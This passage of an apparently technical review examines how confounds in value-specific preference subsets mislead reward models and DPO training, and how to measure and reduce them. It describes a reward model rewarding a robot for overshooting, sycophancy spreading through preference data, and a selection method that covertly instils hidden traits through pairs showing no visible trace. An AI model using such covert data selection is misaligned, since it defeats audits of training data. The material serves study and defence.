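In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth. In nearly all the training movements, the spoon approached from the front, so it got closer to the mouth by moving backwards, towards the head. The reward model learned to reward that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave its highest scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the badly performing robot above the one trained on the true reward.

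The training movements rarely separated direction from closeness, but the robot's own training did, because the highest learned reward lay outside the range of the data. Training a language model against a reward model can also separate two features in this way. If the reward model has learned length along with honesty, it may be accurate on ordinary pairs and still give high scores to answers much longer and emptier than any in the dataset.

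### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested the same ambiguity directly with values. It showed language models a series of one user's choices in which a value always went together with a surface feature, then asked which option the user would choose when the two were separated.

In one example, a user chooses between AI tools for legal work. In the earlier choices, the user always picks a tool that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The test question swaps the update frequencies, so the tool that avoids harm now gives few updates. A model that relies on the value will predict that the user picks this tool, while a model that relies on the surface feature will predict the tool with frequent updates.

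The benchmark has eleven values, six of them duties from the moral philosophy of W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five from Schwartz's list, such as tradition and benevolence. The researchers combined these values with 20 pairs of surface features in eight areas, including healthcare and finance, and sampled 400 combinations. Each prompt showed a model 5, 20 or 40 examples and then one test question. Each combination had ten different questions for each number of examples, which gave 12,000 questions for each of nine models.

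On average, the models' predictions followed the value in 30% of cases and the surface feature in about 70%, where chance is 50%. Every model followed the value less often than chance, from 23% of cases for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Larger models did no better, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often. Llama 3, for instance, scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion. The kind of value mattered more than model size. Scores were 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and among the lowest for honesty and truthfulness, which the benchmark calls fidelity.

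Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their written reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

Crowdworkers checked the materials in three ways:

- 28 people judged whether pairs of options differed in a deep value or in a shallow preference. With the 20 surface features that the researchers kept, and leaving out neutral answers, 91% of judgements matched the intended category.
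- 20 people learned which value a user preferred and predicted that user's choice. They picked the option with that value in 91% of 200 trials.
- 21 people matched options to the intended combinations of value and feature, and were right in 98% of 210 trials.

The materials therefore seem to express what they should. The main limitation is that the models only read the examples in a prompt and were not trained on them. The results show which pattern a finished model finds in ambiguous choices, but training on such choices could have a different effect. The value and the feature also always appeared together in the examples, which Ashkinaze and colleagues describe as a worst case. The nine models are from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, which are now far behind the best models, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones.

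### Training with DPO on correlated features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to value-specific subsets, in which models do train on the pairs. It proves that, with a linear reward like the one above, DPO gives some weight to an irrelevant but correlated feature even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that training changes the model only slightly.

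*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can come to give weight to an accompanying feature. The preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, as when they are longer. Or the difference in the feature between two responses may vary with the difference in the qualities that determine the preference. An average length gap of zero rules out only the first, so a subset that looks balanced may still be confounded.

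Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, by contrast, treat an imperfect correlation as a shortage of informative pairs, which unlimited data would in principle fix. The two views differ mainly in what they assume about training. Even when the loss favours the right weights, as in the table with 5% separating pairs, a model that stays near its starting point never reaches them.

In the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues report an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recommended one of two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value.

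After DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation still held, 74% when it was absent, and 64% when it was reversed. Adding training pairs of about equally good hotels that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, with the preferred hotel picked at random, raised the 64% to 87%.

The model still followed the relevant features more often than not (64%), unlike the models in the Deep Value Benchmark. The relevant features were easier to recognise here because the prompt listed them and it is common knowledge that price matters more than a street number when booking a room. A separate neural network, trained on other data with the same kind of correlation, was right only about 25% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Increasing its training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change its accuracy.

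Readers may not notice the accompanying feature. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared preference pairs written by the same two models with pairs written by a larger pool of models. The prompts and the difference in quality were the same in both sets, but the trained models' rewards developed very differently during training. This suggests that the model trained on the first set had partly learned to recognise traits of the two models that wrote it. The same could happen in a value-specific subset if one model wrote most of the honest responses.

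### When a user states both values and style

In the Deep Value Benchmark, the model must infer the user's values. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave reward models a written profile of the user and tested whether they picked the response that fitted it. Profiles included about 200 statements of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences, such as a preference for warm or concise answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in values, style or both. The study tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges.

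With no profile, the best system chose the fitting response 42% of the time. With the full profile, it reached about 75%. Accuracy was over 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant value and style, so the main difficulty seems to lie in finding the relevant statement among 200. (That last figure is partly a product of the design, since the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly with this information.)

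The test most relevant to confounds made a user's value and style preferences conflict. One response expressed the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other used the preferred style but fitted the values less well. The user's profile didn't specify whether values or style mattered more. On average, the six systems chose the response in the preferred style roughly 66% of the time and the one with the preferred values 34% of the time. The bias remained when the researchers cut the profile to four value statements and four style statements, so the number of value statements doesn't explain it.

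Written reasoning helped two of the four judges, including GPT-4.1 mini, which gained 5 to 6 points when the profile included values. In the Deep Value Benchmark, reasoning had the opposite effect. Perhaps reasoning helps a model find a value that the prompt states, but draws its attention to surface features when it must infer the value.

These results matter for selection because developers use such judges to label and score data. If style affects a judge's choices more than values do, a subset built from those choices may favour a style even when the judge was instructed to select only for a value.

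### Whether the shortcut is a fair guess

Following the surface feature is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has always chosen the tool with frequent updates may just like frequent updates. Crowdworkers classed such preferences as shallow, but a user could reasonably care more about how interruptions affect their working day than about the difference between avoiding harm and correcting errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

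The results with extra examples support part of this objection. Choosing by the value and choosing by the surface feature predict every example equally well, so the probability that the user chooses by the value should be the same after 40 examples as after five. The models' rates were nearly constant, at 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30. A rate of 0.30 may therefore reflect the models' prior expectations about users more than any failure to learn from the examples. It's also unclear whether people would do better, because the crowdworkers who predicted choices already knew which value the user preferred and didn't have to infer it, as the models did.

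The results with explicit instructions are harder to explain as a fair guess. A model told to go by the value doesn't have to decide whether the value or the feature matters more, yet the average was still only 0.33. Models did well when the researchers named the values that the options expressed, so the models probably had trouble working out which value lay behind the choices.

In *EVALUESTEER*, the profile lists the style preferences as the user's own, so a judge that puts them ahead of the user's values is still following one of the user's preferences. The benchmark's rule that values should take priority over style is an assumption about what people would want. That assumption is plausible for a question about abortion or religion, but less so when two responses differ only slightly in their values and one is much easier to read.

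The objection has less force for value induction. A developer who trains a model on an honesty subset wants the model to be honest, not to guess a stranger's taste. If the model learns to write longer answers instead, the training has failed, even if the pairs made it reasonable to infer that length was the goal. If honesty and length always go together in the pairs, better reasoning wouldn't help, because nothing in the pairs shows which one the developer meant. The developer has to supply that information, either with pairs in which the more honest response isn't the longer one or with an instruction.

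## Can a selected subset teach something that no single pair shows?

A careful reader could find most of the confounds described so far, such as length, refusals or bulleted lists, by looking at the pairs. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a subset can also teach a model a trait that none of its pairs visibly expresses. The researchers used a model's probabilities to pick pairs from an ordinary preference dataset. Models trained on those pairs answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish, or kept bringing up an animal that no pair mentioned.

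Aden-Ali and colleagues build on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In that experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Anthropic reports that the effect didn't reliably pass between models built on different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model. Aden-Ali and colleagues' method doesn't need specially generated text, because it only selects from existing responses.

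### Scoring pairs by a model's probabilities

The method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt s that describes the target trait, such as a love of owls. A selector model then computes how likely it would be to write each response in a pair, with and without that prompt. The score is

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

The first bracket is the selector's preference for the chosen response when the system prompt is present, and the second is the same preference without the prompt. A positive score means the prompt makes the selector favour the chosen response more.

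Suppose two responses to a question about budgeting have a log-probability difference of 2.0 without the owl prompt and 2.3 with it. The selector assigns the chosen response about 7 times the probability of the rejected one without the prompt and about 10 times with it. The score is the increase in the log-probability difference, which can be 0.3 even if neither response mentions an owl.

*Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides from a Stanford reading group, lists the remaining steps: divide each score by the length of the responses, discard pairs with negative scores, and keep the highest-scoring fraction of the rest. Swapping the two responses in a pair would make a negative score positive, but the method doesn't do this, so training still rewards the responses that annotators chose, unlike training on the subsets of Arora and colleagues.

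### Animals and Spanish

Shetty (2026), one of the paper's authors, describes the experiments in the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The researchers used OLMo 2 7B to select pairs from Tulu 2.5, a general dataset for training helpful assistants. They kept the top tenth and trained models on them with DPO. They then tested the models without the system prompt, collecting 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge prompts.

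In the animal test, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the selector to love an animal and mention it in everything it wrote. They removed every pair that mentioned the animal. After training, one model answered a question about personal budgeting by comparing finances to a garden, then warned about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

For the language test, the system prompt told the selector to respond only in a given language, and the researchers restricted the training data to English. The trained model still answered English prompts in the target language, such as Spanish.

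*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* also reports that the same subset works on models with different architectures, so the effect isn't limited to the model that selected the pairs. The evidence for this may be broader for animals than for languages. The Stanford slides list several other trained models for the animal test, but only OLMo 2 for an instruction-following test, which seems to be the language test.

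How well the trait is hidden depends on the filter. Removing every pair with the word "elephant" can leave pairs about safaris or ivory. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found such traces in a related experiment, described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A model instructed to favour Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed visible references, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a stronger model, the trained models named Catholicism about half as often. Some of the seemingly hidden signal may therefore be visible but faint. That explanation is harder to argue for the language test, since English text contains no Spanish sentences to imitate.

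### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by a regularity in language models' probabilities. To a good approximation, one list of numbers φ(s) can represent a system prompt and another list ψ(x, y) a prompt with its response, such that

log p(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y)

The dot means the same as in the formula for persona vectors. The lists need about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. If φ(∅) represents having no system prompt, the score becomes

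w ≈ [φ(s) − φ(∅)] · [ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)]

The first bracket is a direction that represents the trait, and the second is the difference between the two responses. Nearly every pair leans slightly towards or away from any given trait, usually for reasons unrelated to the pair's topic. In a random sample these leanings mostly cancel out. Selection keeps the pairs that lean the same way, so their leanings can add up to a large total.

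We can estimate the size of this effect with an idealised calculation. Suppose the difference between two responses has 10,000 independent entries, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one entry measures the trait. We keep the 10% of pairs in which that entry is highest.

| | One selected pair | Sum of 25,000 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trait entry | about 1.75 | about 43,900 |
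| Typical size of any other entry | 1 | 158 |
| Trait's share of the squared length | 0.03% | 89% |

The trait is a negligible part of the difference between the two responses in any one pair, but it dominates when those differences are added up over the selected pairs. In real data, some other differences also remain after averaging, because chosen responses have other features in common, such as being longer or more helpful, and a model learns those as well.

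Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that the argument further assumes that training leaves ψ mostly unchanged and moves φ(∅), the model's default behaviour, in the direction of the sum. Under these assumptions, the trained model acts as if it had the system prompt. If different models also have similar ψ, a subset selected with one model should sometimes affect another.

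Aden-Ali and colleagues also prove a version of this for DPO. Under certain assumptions, when a model fits the selected pairs well, the shift in its preferences on those pairs correlates with the effect of the system prompt. The guarantee covers only the selected pairs. Whether the model will also mention elephants when someone asks about budgeting depends on whether the linear approximation holds more widely, and the experiments are the main evidence for that. Feng and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this effect and subliminal learning from numbers share a mechanism.

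### What this means for value labels

Reading the pairs in a value-specific subset can't rule out a hidden confound. Even if every label in an honesty subset is correct and the two responses match on average in length, formatting and refusals, the pairs could still share a slight leaning towards some other trait. A person who reads 100 of them would probably not notice it, and neither would a language model that judges them one at a time.

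The experiments don't show that this happens by accident. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose a trait in advance, scored every pair for it and kept the highest scores. Selection by visible labels favours a hidden trait only as far as the trait happens to correlate with the label. In the idealised calculation, suppose the trait entry averages 0.05 in an honesty subset of 31,483 pairs, the number in Arora and colleagues' data. The sum is about 1,600, roughly nine times what chance would typically produce, but the average per pair is only a thirty-fifth of what deliberate selection achieves. None of these studies trained models on subsets selected by value labels, so it is unknown whether such a weak leaning changes a model's behaviour.

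The closest evidence of an accidental effect comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues' *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Yet the preference data had only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly give in during any of them. Agreement with the user was also about equally rare in chosen responses (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%).

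Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to users about 22 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the chosen and rejected labels swapped produced 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of models, the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote the responses explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

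The cause here was who wrote the responses, and nobody had selected pairs by value. But selecting by value could create a similar imbalance if one model wrote most of the honest responses. Training could then pass on that model's tendencies as well as its style. Flipping would not help, because the honest responses would still be rewarded.

The signal was also hard to remove. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses matched the change in the model's activations, and removed up to 60,000 of them without reducing the behaviour. Logit-linear selection didn't find a concentrated source either. Training on the 25,000 pairs it scored highest for sycophancy raised the rate by less than 3 points compared with a random 25,000, and in one setting made no difference. The method did work on Tulu 2.5. Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to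 sycophancy already being spread throughout the OLMo 3 set, so that a random sample carried it too.

### Recovering a description of the hidden trait

A researcher can compute a trait's average score in a subset, but only after guessing which trait to measure. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that avoids this guess by searching for a system prompt that makes an untrained model prefer the chosen responses, as measured by the DPO loss. If a short instruction explains the preferences well, it may describe what training on them would teach.

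Searching directly over words works poorly, so SALVE starts with a "soft prompt", lists of numbers that replace words and can be adjusted gradually by training. It then prompts the same model to write out its system prompt. The answers are often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, trying many continuations and keeping those with the lowest loss on a batch of 256 pairs.

Hu and colleagues tested this by selecting subsets of 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in Tulu 2.5, including one selected for sycophancy. They scored the pairs with OLMo 2 1B, then trained that model and four others, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo 3 and Rnj families, on the subsets. The models showed more of the target trait than they did after training on a random subset. This independently confirms that the effect can transfer between model families.

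To judge the recovered prompts, they had one language model read each prompt and make five guesses about how training had changed behaviour, and had another check whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every trained model, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. Random subsets put through the same procedure nearly always gave generic prompts with scores near zero. This control matters because sycophancy is common in assistants, so a model with five guesses might have named it anyway.

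The recovered text isn't always reliable. One prompt for sycophancy contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Someone who didn't already know the dataset's trait would have to decide which part to believe and which of the three searches to trust. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a trait, and they caution that a single prompt may describe only a dataset's strongest effect. In an honesty subset, that effect would probably be honesty, so the search could miss a weaker trait.

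In experiments with number sequences, SALVE also recovered the trait from data that barely changed the models trained on it. So a dataset can contain a trait that a given training run doesn't pass on to the model.

### How training settings change the effect

Feng and colleagues examined which settings pass the trait on. They used logit-linear selection with a love of owls as the trait on four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and varied the amount of regularization, which limits how freely training can change a model. Stronger regularization increased the transfer of the trait, although one would expect a tighter constraint to suppress such side effects.

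In DPO, a higher β constrains the model to stay closer to its starting point. When Feng and colleagues trained models on pairs from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, the models barely acquired a love of owls at β = 0.02. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the trait in every version they trained. Wherever the trait transferred, it was also stronger with low-rank LoRA adapters than when training could change all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that a love of owls is a simple change to a model, and that constrained training favours simple changes.

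For each setting, their comparisons use the learning rate that produced the most owls while the model still wrote coherent stories, so a developer who raises β without adjusting the learning rate may see a different result. The effect of adapter size is also unclear. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post from the same group, the trait grew stronger with larger adapters, but in the November paper it weakened or stayed level.

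Arora and colleagues used LoRA and a β of 0.1 for their main results, within the range where Feng and colleagues found transfer. This doesn't mean their subsets contained a hidden trait. In their experiments, the target values became less common as β rose, so a higher β might weaken the value a developer wants while strengthening a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of training data should consider how developers will use it, because the same pairs can have little effect in one training run and a strong effect in another.

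## How can the confounds be measured and reduced?

A researcher can measure most visible confounds in a value-specific subset before training by comparing the rewarded and rejected responses in each pair. Reducing these confounds is harder because most remedies discard pairs or add text from another model, and correcting for one feature can make a model rely more on another.

### Measuring the gaps in a subset

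The simplest diagnosis is a table of feature gaps for length, lists, refusals, hedging and any other feature that might accompany the value. If a feature is either present or absent, the relevant pairs are those in which only one response has it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted such pairs in a sample of 2,500 from the Skywork collection, which is used to train many open reward models. Annotators had chosen the response with the feature 65.5% of the time for lists and 54.4% of the time for technical jargon. In a value-specific subset, the equivalent count is how often training rewards the response with the feature, regardless of which one annotators chose. The table needs separate figures for each source dataset, since opposite gaps can cancel out in the total.

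One can also measure how well length alone predicts which response in a pair is rewarded. If the longer response is rewarded in 70% of pairs, a model can lower its loss substantially without learning to detect the value. A model can rely heavily on length even when the figure is close to 50%. Singhal and colleagues found this in reward models trained on WebGPT, where the longer response had won only 55.7% of the time.

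A logistic regression extends this test to several features at once. Movva and colleagues used one to predict annotators' choices while controlling for length, and the same method could predict the value label. If length, lists and refusals together identify the rewarded response in, say, 75% of held-out pairs, the model may also be able to learn to favor rewarded responses without learning the value.

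Researchers can't use any of these figures to distinguish a confound from a feature that is part of the value itself, so they have to decide which features belong to the value before removing any.

### Control subsets

Feature gaps show what a model could learn from a subset. Researchers can test what it actually learned by training the same model on control subsets and comparing the results.

| Control subset | Rival explanation it removes | Explanations it leaves open |
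|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, equal in number, with the original marks | The amount of training, and preference training in general | Source datasets, flipping, length, style |
| Random pairs, with the same number from each dataset and the same share flipped | Also the source datasets and the loss of the annotators' judgement | Length, style, refusals |
| The same, but with length gaps that match those of the value-specific subset | Also length | Style, refusals, other values |

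In each pair of the length-matched control, either both responses or neither should be labeled as expressing the target value. Otherwise, training on the control would also teach the model some of that value.

Suppose a model validates users 9 points more often after training on an empathy subset. The increase is 4 points after training on random pairs from the same datasets, and 7 points if those random pairs are chosen to match the empathy subset's length gaps. Then about 4 of the 9 points come from preference training in general and 3 from length. The other 2 could come from empathy or from something that accompanies it, such as an informal tone. This subtraction assumes that the effects add up. It also requires several runs of each kind, since a difference of 2 points means little if two random subsets differ by 3.

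*Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a random control to test a method for selecting preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 30% of pairs that the method ranked highest, then had a judge model compare the model's answers with GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. On the version of the data with the most conflicting labels, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.7%, compared with 16.4% after training on all the pairs. Training on a random 30% gave 18.8%, so the smaller amount of data can't explain 5.9 of the 8.3 points gained.

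### Balancing by length

A researcher who finds a length gap can remove pairs until it disappears. Suppose an honesty subset has 1,000 pairs, and the honest response is longer in 700 and shorter in 300. Randomly dropping 400 of the 700 leaves 600 pairs, and the longer response is rewarded in half of them.

But the lengths may still differ on average. If the honest response is 80 words longer in the first group and 20 words shorter in the second, the average gap falls only from +50 to +30 words. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing within narrow ranges of length difference. For example, for every pair in which the preferred response was about 20 tokens longer, they kept one in which it was about 20 tokens shorter. This method discards more data, because pairs with a large gap in one direction may have few counterparts in the other.

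Balancing can also change the mix of topics. Suppose half of the 1,000 pairs are about medicine and half are about everyday matters, and honest medical answers are usually longer because they list conditions.

| | Medical: honest longer | Medical: honest shorter | Everyday: honest longer | Everyday: honest shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
| After balancing the total | 193 | 50 | 107 | 250 |
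| After balancing each topic | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

Balancing length only across the whole dataset, so that the longer response wins half of all pairs, lowers the medical share from 50% to about 40%. The longer response still wins 79% of the medical pairs but only 30% of the everyday ones, so a model that can identify the topic from the prompt can still use length to predict the preferred response. Balancing each topic separately removes these patterns, but then only a sixth of the pairs are about medicine, which leaves few examples of honesty where it may matter most.

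A large subset remains usable after such losses. At the same 70:30 ratio, the empathy subset would shrink from 66,509 pairs to about 39,900. The smallest subset that Arora and colleagues built, for violence, would shrink from 637 pairs to 382, fewer than the 500 they required for a value. Balancing a second feature with a similar imbalance would leave about 229. With so few pairs, an unrelated feature could by chance favour the rewarded response in up to about 56% of them, so removing two known confounds may introduce another.

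Weighting pairs loses less data than dropping them. If each of the 700 pairs counts 3/7 as much as each of the 300, the two directions have equal influence and every text stays in the training set. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the result is equivalent to about 840 equally weighted pairs, compared with 600 after dropping. The violence subset would keep the equivalent of 535. But weighting by direction has the same problems as dropping with topics and the size of the gaps.

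Balancing worked best for Singhal and colleagues on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The correlation between reward and length went from 0.55 to −0.09, although the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. A language model trained with this reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 after standard training, and simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, where reward still rose with length after balancing, the language model won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. They suggest that the technical questions offered other features that were easy to learn. A subset with noisy value labels may lack such features.

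They also tried adding pairs instead of removing them. In each new pair, the preferred response was one that had lost in the original data, and the rejected one was a winning response to a different prompt. This taught the reward model to prefer a mediocre answer to the question over a good answer to some other question. It reduced the correlation between the model's scores and response length on all three datasets (from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT) without any loss of accuracy.

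### Rewriting responses to change one feature

Another way to separate a value from length is to edit some of the responses. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a language model could lengthen the less honest response in 200 of the 700 pairs where it is shorter, until it is the longer one. That would give 500 pairs in each direction without discarding any pairs or changing the prompts.

Researchers also use rewritten responses to measure how much a reward model cares about a feature. The quantity they want is the average of

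R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without the feature)

over many prompts x, where R is the reward and the two versions of y are otherwise identical. In practice a rewriting model changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews so that they did or didn't begin with one. A reward model should be indifferent to the first letter. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, without any instruction to do so.

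One review with typos and an initial vowel had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o's version without the initial vowel scored −5.6, so beginning with a vowel appears to lower the reward by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite its own version to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero, because neither has typos. Across the whole experiment, the estimates from single rewrites became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero.

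The method assumes that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and that these changes add to the reward independently of the feature under study. The first assumption is doubtful for many values. Making a response more empathetic usually adds words and making it less empathetic removes them, so the two rewrites will still differ in length. The estimate then includes the effect of the extra words, which is an error if they are padding rather than part of how the response expresses empathy.

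When Reber and colleagues applied the rewriting method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, since long responses differ from short ones in many other ways. Rewriting is also fairly cheap, at about $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

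### The experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to test reward models on five features, then tried to correct the models with added training pairs. The features were length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many general statements in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they produced two answers to each of 100 questions, meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

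The four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. Three general language models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half of the time.

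To correct the reward models, the researchers looked for pairs in which neither response had a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the chosen response stayed preferred. The researchers then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding 250 ordinary pairs for structure and for jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

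| Feature | Preference for the answer with more of the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

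Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. It lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9% and reduced the preference for longer answers to 45.2%.

Only the results for vagueness and jargon show a clear improvement in agreement with people, and for vagueness those people were the researchers themselves. The slight increases for structure and sycophancy are within the margin of error, but Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a plausible reason for them. People liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did, and liked sycophantic ones somewhat more than the models did, so there was no excess to correct. Yet in every added pair, the response with the feature was the rejected one, which teaches a model to avoid the feature rather than to be indifferent to it.

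It would be safer to add pairs to a value-specific subset so that the more honest response is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. Both responses in each pair should also go through the rewriting model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their test pairs, but in their training pairs GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected response, so a reward model could have lowered its loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's writing.

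### Relabelling a small number of pairs

Sometimes the responses are fine and only the preference labels are wrong. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users strongly disliked refusals, even when the alternative was unsafe. They ranked response pairs by the strength of the contrast between a refusal and its alternative, and swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B on the relabelled data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

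Without relabelling, the model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected by chance. With 1,000 swapped pairs, it was right on 46.2%. Changes in its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

Arora and colleagues also flipped pairs, but they flipped about half of each subset based on one label per response. Movva and colleagues changed only the pairs with the clearest contrast in a feature whose effect they had already measured. Movva and colleagues also reversed a preference they considered wrong in itself, whereas flipping for empathy or humor often overrides annotators who had good reasons for their choice.

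If 1,000 pairs can make a reward model much safer, as in this experiment, a similar number from a privacy subset could teach one to prefer refusals. Testing the model on harmless requests would show whether it had learned to protect privacy or to prefer refusals in general.

### Scoring pairs before training

Some methods give each pair a score for how useful its contrast is, so that a researcher can select better pairs from the start. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the difference that training should teach by the total difference between the responses:

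DCRM = [σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are a reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The edit distance e is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training. If r⁺ − r⁻ is 1, a pair with e = 50 and p = 10 scores 0.0038, and a pair with e = 400 and p = 60 scores 0.0005. The second pair scores lower because its responses differ much more in other ways, while the difference in quality is the same.

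Across training sets built from UltraFeedback prompts, the average score correlated at 0.59 with how much DPO improved a model on AlpacaEval. Huang and Goyal then generated several responses to each prompt and trained on the pair with the highest score. Llama 3.2 1B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.8% this way, compared with 22.8% when trained on the pair with the largest reward difference. Pairs that differ very little have few confounds, but models also learn little from them. In a separate test with Llama 2 7B, leaving the reward difference out of the score lowered the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%.

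Huang and Goyal also compared how the two responses in each training pair differed with how a model's answers changed after training. The two distributions were similar for both relevant features such as helpfulness and irrelevant ones such as writing style. This supports tabulating feature gaps before training, since they give some indication of what the model will learn.

To use the score for a value, one would replace the reward difference with the difference in how strongly the two responses express that value. But the denominator measures only the size of the difference between responses, not its direction. If the more honest response is always 20 words longer, the score barely drops, although this is a worse confound than a 200-word difference where the longer response is random. The score also penalises values such as empathy, which can change the wording of a whole response.

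Zhang and colleagues built a length correction into the selection method. They simulated a dataset in which each pair was rated on only one of UltraFeedback's four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. Small reward models estimated the ratings on the other three, and the method kept pairs on which the ratings agreed. To stop the reward models from favouring longer responses, the researchers trained them on a more balanced sample and subtracted a penalty proportional to the difference in length between the two responses. Without these two corrections, the reward models' length bias passed through the selected pairs into the language model, whose responses became 11% longer on AlpacaEval and whose length-adjusted win rate fell from 24.7% to 22.1%.

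The corrections could be useful for value-specific subsets, but the selection criterion would not be. Pairs in which the honest response is also more helpful and more truthful are good for training a generally better assistant, but they are poorly suited to isolating the effect of honesty because helpfulness and truthfulness become confounds.

### Changing the training loss

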